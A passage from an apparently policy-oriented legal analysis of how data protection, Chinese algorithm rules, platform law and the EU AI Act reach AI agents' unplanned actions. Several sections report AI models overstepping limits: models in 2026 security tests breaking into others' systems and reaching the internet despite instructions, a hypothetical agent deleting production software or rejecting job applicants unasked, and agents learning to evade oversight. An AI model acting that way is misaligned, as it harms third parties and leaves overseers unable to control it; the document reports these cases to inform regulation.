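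The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, has concentrated on parts of AI other than agents. In July 2026 it adopted draft guidelines on collecting web data for generative AI, which Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* calls the first comprehensive GDPR framework on the subject. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on how data protection law fits with the EU AI Act. The best-known fines concern chatbots. In 2025 the Italian authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because it had no valid legal basis for its data processing. How an authority would treat an agent's unplanned act must therefore still be inferred largely from the guidance.

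In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a self-regulatory pact on how agents collect, process and use personal information. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine among the first 31 signatories. They promised risk controls at each stage from collection to storage and processing, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). Officials from the industry ministry and the market regulator attended the launch. Because the pact is self-regulatory, a person whose data an agent misuses still has to rely on the statute.

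A second pact, which the Payment and Clearing Association of China drew up under the central bank's guidance and published in August, deals with the booking step. 吴 (2026), in *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》*, reports that members must limit what an agent may pay for and sign agreements with users that make responsibilities clear. Members are also asked to develop a "know your agent" check, similar to the checks banks already make on their customers. They must notify the association before they let agents start payments on their own. The pact comes closer to the problem of the overpriced laptop than the privacy statute does, because it concerns the user's authority as well as the user's data.

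Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, issued a broader pact on 4 November. They promised to protect users' right to know, to choose and to keep final control (东方财富网, *中国信通院、华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、抖音等，共同抵制→*, 2026). They also promised to guard against agents that exceed their authority, leak private information or get out of control (崔, *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, 2026).

### Harm without personal data

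Suppose the firm tells an agent to free up space on its servers, and the agent deletes the software that runs a packaging line, stopping production for a day. The files contained no personal data, so there is no controller and no data protection authority has power to act. The AEPD's guidance expressly excludes agents that process no personal data.

Even if the deleted files contained a few names, data protection law would not help the firm much, because it protects the people named and not the firm's output. Similarly, the law covers how the agent that bought the €2,400 laptop read the user's files, but the user's complaint is about the money.

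Defenders of data protection law can answer that agents like the one on the packaging line are the exception. Agents are useful largely because they can work with mailboxes, calendars and customer records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches types of agent to the EU laws that their actions trigger, and it lists the GDPR for customer service, recruitment, finance and sales. The controls the GDPR requires also prevent other kinds of harm. For example, a firm that limits an agent's permissions to protect its customers' data also makes the agent less likely to delete something else.

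This is a good argument about prevention, and it is probably right for office assistants. It is weaker for coding agents, which can do a lot of damage through their access to code and servers without reading any personal data. For these agents, Nannini and colleagues list the AI Act and the EU's law on the security of digital products, but not the GDPR. Prevention also doesn't help the firm with the stopped packaging line, which needs someone to pay for the lost day.

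### Conversion, drift or layering

The GDPR's rules on controllers and automated decisions have kept the same wording since 2016, and neither SCHUFA nor the Spanish guidance converts them to a new purpose. SCHUFA comes closest, but the GDPR's preamble already gave the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision, so the court closed a loophole while keeping to the rule's original purpose. The Spanish guidance is ordinary application, since it fits existing duties to a new tool and covers only personal data. An authority would be converting the GDPR if it began to use it as a general safety law for agents.

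The case for drift is stronger here, and the drift runs in two directions. The GDPR covers automated processing and organised files, so it covers an agent's memory but not what a human assistant remembers about a colleague's health. As firms hand such work to agents, the same text reaches more of office life, which is the expanding kind of drift that Galvin and Hacker describe. At the same time, the right to erasure may protect people less when copies spread across memories, logs and outside services. The guidance treats this as a risk but does not measure it, so this weakening is plausible but unproven. HIPAA is a clearer candidate for weakening. It never covered consumer apps, so if patients move their records from hospitals into assistants, it will protect a smaller share of health information without any change in its text.

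California is a case of layering, because its regulator added rules on automated decisions to a statute that stayed in force. China is layering too, though much of the new layer is soft law. The pacts and security guidelines for organisations using agents supplement the Personal Information Protection Law, whose text has not changed. A national standards committee issued the guidelines on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. Some of the new layers reduce the burden. Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists simpler compliance for small handlers of personal information among the measures of mid-2026, and those handlers could include a small company that runs an agent over its customers' mail.

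## Algorithm and content rules when the output is an action

China has written more rules specifically for algorithms and AI-generated content than the EU or the US, mostly by adding one whenever a new kind of product appeared. Five sets of these rules took effect between 2022 and 2026. All of them assume that software produces something for a person to read, watch or hear. An agent does that too, but its harmful output may be a payment, a booking or a deleted folder.

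### China's five rules

| Rule and date in force | Trigger | Main duties | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 1 March 2022 | Using an algorithm to provide information to users online | Review the algorithm, let users switch recommendations off, file the algorithm with the regulator, assess security | The service provider |
| Deep synthesis (synthetic media), 10 January 2023 | Running an online service that generates or edits text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes | Check users' real identities, label the output, file the algorithm, assess security | The provider and the companies that supply its technology |
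| Generative AI, 15 August 2023 | Generating content for the public in mainland China | Take responsibility for the content, stop illegal content, file the algorithm, assess security | The provider, even if it offers only a programming interface |
| Labelling, 1 September 2025 | Coming within the three earlier rules | Add a visible or audible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata | Providers, platforms that carry the content and users who publish it |
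| Humanlike interaction, 15 July 2026 | Simulating a person's character to offer the public continuous emotional interaction | Assess security, guard against dependence, protect minors | The provider and app stores |

Filing means registering an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, and submitting a self-assessment. Under the rules on recommendation and generative AI, only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have to file and carry out a security assessment. Providers of humanlike services must carry out a security assessment at launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

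### Where the triggers stop

The recommendation provisions cover algorithms only when they provide information to users. This limit applies even to the listed type that *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) translates as "dispatching and decision-making", which is covered when, for example, a delivery platform tells a courier which order to collect. The provisions would therefore cover a shopping agent while it ranked laptops, but arguably not once it paid for one.

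Two prohibitions come closer to regulating conduct by barring recommendation providers from using algorithms to register fake accounts or post fake comments, or to disrupt another company's online service. If an agent opens a false account because it needs one to finish a task, it is unclear whether its provider has "used" an algorithm in this way. The maximum fine for fake accounts is 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000) unless another law sets a different penalty. The provisions set no fine of their own for disrupting another service.

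The deep-synthesis rules apply further up the supply chain. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, extend most duties on training data, technical reviews and filing to a provider's "technical supporters". That would include a company whose model runs inside another firm's app. But the definition covers only technology that creates or edits information, so it excludes software that only moves money or changes a setting.

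The most important limit for agents at work is in the 2023 measures on generative AI. Article 2, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The firm whose agent deleted the software for its packaging line did not offer the agent to the public, so on this wording the measures would not apply to it. It is less certain whether they apply to a vendor that sells agents only to businesses, because they don't define "the public".

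Even a provider covered by the measures has duties mainly about content. It must stop illegal content, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. It must also act when it discovers users doing something illegal with the service, but an agent can cause harm while its user does nothing wrong.

Labels have a similar limitation. Suppose the travel assistant from the previous section emails a hotel. Under AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the provider may have to mark the message as AI-generated. The hotel would then know that software wrote the message, but not whether the guest approved it. A payment or a deletion has no obvious place for a label. The EU has a comparable gap. European Commission guidelines exclude source code from the AI Act's duty to mark synthetic content, and many agents act by writing code.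 Chinese regulators do enforce their labelling rules. MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* reports action against apps linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

### The withdrawals of July 2026

On 3 July 2026 ByteDance told users of Doubao, its AI assistant, that the "agent" feature would close on 15 July. Alibaba notified users of its rival app, Qwen, the next day. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen planned to disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen were China's two largest consumer AI apps, with roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March.

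The word "agent" is misleading here. Both apps had let people turn a general chatbot into a named assistant, tutor, role-playing character or companion with a fixed personality and tone. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes these personas from autonomous agents that shop, book and automate office work. Chinese uses *zhinengti* for both, so readers could easily take a headline about the end of agents on Doubao to mean that the government had stopped software from acting on its own.

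The measures that took effect on 15 July cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools, as long as these involve no such interaction. A draft from December 2025 had covered humanlike AI in general. AI Safety in China describes the narrower scope as one of several changes that made compliance easier for industry.

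Doubao's notice attributed the change to "product function adjustments", and neither ByteDance nor Alibaba answered questions for Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). But *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, as regulators had not yet published detailed standards. Liu Dingding, an industry commentator, suggested in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) that the companies wanted to invest less in features with little commercial prospect. Both motives may have played a part, but three competitors closed much the same feature within about two weeks, which suggests that the measures were the main reason.

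The companies seem to have withdrawn more than they had to. A custom tutor that does not offer emotional interaction is exempt, but the companies removed such tutors along with the virtual boyfriends. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) notes that all three companies removed the custom personas and left their general-purpose assistants alone. ByteDance had launched a paid version of Doubao with agent capabilities only weeks earlier. The companies therefore withdrew software that mostly talked and kept the software that carries out tasks.

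The loss was serious for some users. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, and told Fu (2026), in *I still miss him*, that she had cried for days. Others tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old conversations to different apps. ByteDance pointed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which specialises in personas. According to Just Security, smaller companion apps also kept running, which suggests that some of the activity moved elsewhere.

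These measures may be right to target companions, since emotional dependence is a real risk and regulators had no reason to apply the same rules to a spreadsheet assistant. The difficulty comes when a product is both a companion and a task assistant. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm them, and must intervene when it detects that a user is suffering a major loss of property. Both duties apply if a companion with access to a bank account talks its user into emptying it, but neither applies if a shopping agent with no personality empties the same account by mistake.

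It may also be unclear who has to comply. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for being vague about key concepts and the position of the regulated parties, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That would help where one company supplies the model and another builds the companion.

### Platform law in the EU and the US

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates intermediaries, which are companies that carry or store information supplied by other people, such as social networks, online marketplaces and cloud storage providers. If an agent posts something on a social network from its user's account, the DSA applies much as it would if the user had typed the post. Anyone can report the post as illegal. The network must process the report and give the account holder reasons if it removes the post. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly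 users in the EU must also assess how automated exploitation of their services adds to wider risks, such as harm to elections. These duties fall on the network, not on the company that supplied the agent.

The DSA is less useful when an agent buys something. It requires marketplaces to check the identity of their traders but not of their buyers, and it doesn't treat a shop that sells only its own goods as an intermediary. It wouldn't help the user whose agent bought the €2,400 laptop.

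A user's rights under the DSA after a deletion depend on whose agent made it. If a social network's moderation agent wrongly removes a post, the user is entitled to reasons, including whether the decision was automated, and on most platforms can complain through a process that must not rely on software alone. If a user's own agent deletes the files in her cloud folder, the storage company has only followed an instruction from her account, and the DSA gives her no claim against the agent's vendor.

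US federal law starts by protecting online services rather than imposing duties on them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A forum is therefore normally protected if an agent posts something defamatory there. The company behind the agent probably isn't, because Section 230 does not cover information that a company helped to create. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument in a case against Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover text written by AI.

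US appeals courts already disagree about whether platforms can be sued over what they recommend. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had attempted a "blackout challenge". It held that TikTok's recommendation of such videos to her was the company's own speech. Other appeals courts had protected platforms from lawsuits over their recommendations.

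A purchase is even further from what Section 230 protects. In 2019 the federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected a challenge by HomeAway and Airbnb to a Santa Monica rule that barred rental sites from taking bookings for unregistered homes. The court found that Section 230 didn't block the rule because it regulated bookings rather than listings. By the same reasoning, a vendor probably couldn't use Section 230 as a defence for its agent's purchases, though the user would still need some other law to sue under. Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. If a moderation agent removes too much, an American platform may therefore have a defence where a European one would owe the user an explanation.

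The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, whether a person or an agent posted them. The act also makes it a crime to publish such images, but only knowingly, so a user whose agent posted one without the user's knowledge probably would not have committed the offence. The act does not cover purchases or the deletion of anything else.

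### The case for filing as a lever

A defender of the Chinese system could reply that what triggers the rules matters less than the control that comes with them. Consumer agents nearly always run on a language model that also writes text for the public, so their providers are already subject to the content rules. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider has to file its algorithm and report any change to the filed details within ten working days. The authorities can ask how the model works and what data went into it. If they find a significant security risk, the deep-synthesis rules let them ask the provider to suspend new registrations or other services. App stores must check that filings and assessments are in order and can remove an app that lacks them. Identity checks make it possible to trace the person behind an account.

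A company in that position will probably fix an agent that misspends its users' money if the CAC asks, whether or not a payment counts as content. Shanghai's internet regulator announced on 26 June 2026 that more than 14,000 non-compliant agents were gone from platforms there. Large companies also responded quickly in the companion case, where all three had closed the features by the day the measures took effect.

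This argument is strong for big consumer apps but weaker for unplanned actions. The violations that Ma and Zhang describe mostly concern content, impersonation and data, including agents that posed as official bodies, offered vulgar role-play or promoted gambling. The filing and assessment rules also have limited reach. The draft measures on generative AI would have required a security assessment from every provider serving the public, but the final version requires one only where a service could sway opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023). A popular chatbot easily meets that test, but an agent that reconciles invoices probably does not. A firm that uses its agent only internally may have nothing to file.

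Identity checks show whose account the agent used, but not who should answer for an act the account holder never chose. Filing gives the CAC a company to contact if it decides to act, but a victim can't make it intervene or get compensation through the filing system if it does. The May 2026 framework for agents deals with their actions more directly, but because it is policy, it doesn't give victims a remedy either.

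### Mostly layering

China has built each new set of rules on earlier ones. The generative AI measures use the 2022 filing system, the labelling measures take their scope from the three earlier rules, and the humanlike-interaction measures use the 2022 filing system again. Latham & Watkins stress that the newest measures supplement the existing framework rather than replace it. The debate over a comprehensive Chinese AI law is partly about whether to continue this approach.

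In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) see regulators moving beyond algorithms and content to AI's effects on people's minds, behaviour and relationships. They also point to new standards for humanoid robots, which deal with physical safety. Adding rules for software that acts would fit this pattern.

The filing system began as a register of recommendation algorithms. New rules openly extended it to generative models and AI companions, so this is still layering. If the CAC began using filing reviews to control what agents may buy or delete, without any change to the text of the rules, that would be conversion. It could already be doing so informally, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

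In the EU, treating an agent's post like any other post is an ordinary application of the DSA. In the US, the Take It Down Act adds a new layer alongside Section 230. The TikTok ruling is closer to conversion, because the judges read Section 230's 1996 wording in a way that removes protection other courts had granted.

China's content rules are mostly silent on actions. They never protected people from an unwanted purchase or a lost file, whether a person or a program was responsible, so agents haven't taken that protection away. The exemption for internal use, however, could be a case of drift. When it took effect in 2023, public chatbots were the most visible form of generative AI. As more of the work moves to agents inside firms, the exemption leaves a larger share of AI use outside the measures. Proving drift would take figures on how much of the use, and how much of the harm, has moved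 inside firms.

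## The EU AI Act: rules for systems with a stated purpose and for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers systems whose outputs, including decisions, can influence physical or virtual environments, so it can apply to an agent's payments or deletions as well as to the text it writes. Unlike data protection or platform law, it is a law about AI, but it still belongs among the older statutes because legislators designed it before agents were in wide use. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with particular products in mind, such as software that sorts job applications. The member states and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

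In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act depends on assumptions that agents undermine. The Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that its developers and users have distinct roles.

### What the provider intends

The Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues think this was deliberate, since a definition based on what a system does should not need updating with every new design. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions are enough to cover agents, although the Commission's thinking on the subject is "only preliminary".

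An agent usually combines a general-purpose model with an AI system built around it, which includes an interface, tools and memory. The Act regulates the model and the system separately, and different companies may supply them. An agent that chooses its own means still counts as an AI system, because the Act's definition allows for varying autonomy, adaptation after release and implicit objectives.

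The Act then sorts systems by risk. It bans nine practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, and requires some others to disclose that they are AI or to mark what they generate. It sets no duties for the rest. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that about 85% of systems would be in this group.

Some of the Act's bans can cover behaviour that nobody designed. The Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age, disability or economic situation if the objective or the effect is to distort that person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. If an AI sales agent learned that frightened pensioners buy more insurance and began to frighten them, the vendor could not defend itself by showing that nobody had planned this.

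Whether a system is high-risk, by contrast, generally depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A vendor might sell an office agent for mail, calendars and documents. A manager with 200 applications for a warehouse job asks the agent to arrange ten interviews. The agent ranks the applicants, invites the top ten and sends the others rejections. The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, but the manager asked only for interviews and the vendor sold only an office assistant.

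The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address part of this problem by treating high-risk uses as intended when a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising contradicts the exclusion. A vendor that promises an agent for "any office task" would therefore be supplying a high-risk system.

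The guidelines also make it harder to avoid the rules by dividing work among several agents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that if one agent feeds information to another that makes the decision, the two count as a single system. According to another firm, Arthur Cox, having a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

If the vendor had instead sold a scheduling tool and clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the tool would probably not be high-risk, even though it had rejected 190 people. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. An employer can take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but it is doubtful that a manager does this by asking for ten interviews. Nobody would then owe the applicants the Act's high-risk protections, although the GDPR's rule on automated decisions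 would still cover them. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

No provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

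| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; the Commission's powers to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content for certain systems already on the market |
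| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. They were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

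The delay also affects which agents the rules will cover. Most high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start will fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. An agent that merely begins to behave differently would have the same design, so an older recruitment agent could remain outside the rules for years.

### From assessment to substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logs, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For recruitment and most other listed uses, the provider does this itself. The method comes from EU product safety law, under which manufacturers check machines such as lifts before selling them. Unlike a lift, which can do only a limited number of things, an agent may take more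 routes to its goal than any set of tests will cover.

Nannini and colleagues want providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They also argue that limits on its permissions should be enforced outside the language model. For example, a payment service that rejects anything above €1,000 is easier to assess than a model instructed not to overspend. The security tests of 2026 support this advice, since Anthropic's models accessed the internet even though they had been told they were offline.

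Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this approach ill-suited to software meant to work largely without people.

They are partly right. The manager's calendar shows ten interviews but not how the agent chose them, and by the time she thinks of the stop button, the agent has sent the rejections. But Article 14 ties the safeguards to the system's autonomy and risks, and does not require a person to approve every step. A provider could make the agent show its ranking and wait before rejecting anyone. This would make the agent less convenient, which seems a reasonable tradeoff in recruitment.

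Article 14 is weaker when the agent itself tends to keep going. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, may teach an agent to evade oversight. Article 14 also gives the overseer the power to stop the agent, but does not expressly require that the agent have a way to abandon its task. In Anthropic's January case, the model broke into other people's systems after it could not abort its task.

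After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The provider normally has 15 days after learning of a serious incident, which can include serious harm to property, to report it to a national authority. The agent that deleted the packaging line's software might have caused such harm, but clearing space on a server isn't a listed high-risk use, so the agent's vendor would have no duty to monitor or report. Even for a high-risk agent, much of the evidence may be on the customer's computers, where the vendor can't see it.

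The last step is to determine whether the system has undergone a "substantial modification", which would require the provider to assess it again. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

This works well enough when somebody makes the change. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model and the agent no longer meets the accuracy requirement, the vendor has to repeat the assessment, unless the original assessment allowed for the replacement. If the employer connects a recruitment agent to a new data source, the employer may have made the modification and taken on the provider's duties.

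The question is harder when the agent changes through use. Suppose it remembers which past recruits stayed longest and gradually comes to favour people from one part of town. The definition of substantial modification doesn't say that a person must make the change, so this could count as one. The Act exempts learning that the provider determined in advance and documented, but the vendor can hardly have determined a preference it didn't know about. The European Commission considers that a system's evolution has, in principle, no legal effect, but it expects providers of high-risk systems to anticipate such developments, and a substantial modification may require a new assessment.

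An agent may also receive a strange application and do something that no test covered, even though the system hasn't changed since its release. In that case, the rules on substantial modification don't apply, and the provider has to deal with the episode through risk management and monitoring.

Nannini and colleagues call a change in an agent's conduct during use "runtime behavioural drift", a concept unrelated to the drift of a law. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Article 12 supports this conclusion because it requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, and a provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed cannot produce those logs.

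This conclusion would still allow a provider to sell an agent with a fixed model version, limited memory and full logs, and it doesn't apply to agents outside the high-risk class. But it suggests that the agents most likely to surprise people will be the hardest to sell lawfully for recruitment or credit, which is probably what the legislators would have wanted.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

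The chapter on general-purpose models applies regardless of a model's intended purpose. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, unless they release the models under a free and open-source licence. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes from very advanced capabilities and could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. These models also carry heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. The Commission has noted that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designation.

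Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, details how providers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, but the Act still binds the company, which must show compliance in another way. The Commission has not requested formal standards for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament notes that only formal standards create a legal presumption of compliance.

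The Code requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them or resists a change to its goals. Unlike the rules for systems, the Act's rules for general-purpose models and their detailed guidance deal directly with a model that does things nobody specified.

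The 2026 security tests do not fit these categories perfectly. Claude did not resist shutdown, and its attacks were basic and fairly small. But it ignored evidence that its targets were real, and Anthropic could not reliably direct it. A cautious provider would treat such conduct as an early sign of loss of control, and the Code requires providers to study a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

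Evaluations under the Code should reflect how people will use the model, including the tools it will have, and external evaluators normally take part. Realistic testing is sensible, but for an agent it carries some of the risks of actual use. The 2026 incidents all came from tests that gave models tools and an aggressive task.

The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. Providers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Officials quoted by Foo (2026) for Reuters said that in the summer cases OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission before they told the public. However, a provider can't report an incident until it knows about it, and Anthropic learned of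 its January incident in August.

Another commitment concerns who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) describes four roles that providers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance. It also covers the money, staff and computing power these roles need. The roles may help an authority find the right person to question, but they do not give an outside victim a claim.

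Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). But most of the duties for general-purpose AI fall on the model's provider. A vendor that adds tools, prompts and a payment card to somebody else's model has usually not trained anything, so it does not become a model provider. If its agent is not high-risk either, the vendor has few duties under the Act beyond the bans and the transparency rules. The AI Office can question the model's provider, but one deleted server or one bad purchase is far from a systemic risk.

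### When a model escapes a test

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers available if talks are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

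The EU quickly began using its formal powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office wanted to know, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

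The companies may have a good defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives both positions in more detail.

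Scannell has the better argument on the wording. Under the Act, placing on the market and putting into service both mean supplying something, and a company whose model breaks out of a test has not supplied it to anyone. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental internet connection hardly qualifies.

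The Commission has a stronger argument in the chapter on models, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treats later versions from the same large training run as one model, so the exemption would be harder to claim if the version that escaped belonged to a model already on the market. It would be easiest to claim for something like Anthropic's internal research model, unless that model also came from a released one. Strangely, a company would then have fewer duties for an experimental model than for a finished product, even if both broke into the same firm.

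### Artefacts, many hands and few officials

Gardhouse and colleagues draw three broader lessons from the Act. The first is that rules built around a particular model or system will probably miss risks that arise when an agent is deployed in a real setting.

Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The agent found good suppliers, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pushed and offered to deliver goods in person. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's performance measures, such as accuracy and robustness, are poorly suited to such failures. It is indeed hard to say which single output was inaccurate. But the Act would not require a shopkeeping agent to be accurate,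 because such agents are not on its high-risk list.

The criticism of the Act's focus on single artefacts is right about permissions. An office agent that can delete files can do far more damage than one that can only read them, but both have the same risk class if they have the same intended purpose. The criticism is less persuasive for the model chapter, which requires providers to consider tools and autonomy. The draft guidelines also extend beyond the single artefact by treating several connected agents as one system.

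The second lesson concerns the problem of many hands, in which so many companies contribute to an agent that responsibility becomes fragmented. The Act responds mainly by requiring companies to share information. Model providers must generally give documentation to system providers, who must give instructions to deployers if the system is high-risk. This helps if the upstream company knows about the danger, but emergent behaviour may first appear when a deployer uses the agent. The Act also provides for incident reports and monitoring data to go back up the chain, though mainly for high-risk systems. The Commission is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain, which could clarify who has to act when the provider and the deployer each have only some of the relevant information.

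The third lesson concerns the authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues think that occasional checks don't suit software that acts continuously, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. They also worry about how work is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The Omnibus partly addresses this by centralising in the AI Office the oversight of systems built on general-purpose models. But a national authority would probably still supervise an agent that one company builds on another's model.

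The AI Office's staff numbers support the concern about capacity. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before enforcement began. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Earlier in the year, Agence Europe counted 40 of the Office's 140 staff as working on AI safety. With more than 30 companies under questioning, that was little more than one specialist for each. The Commission also plans to pay for outside evaluation capacity, but doesn't expect it to be working until 2027. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act, told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, a problem that a larger staff would only partly solve.

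### Layering now, perhaps drift later

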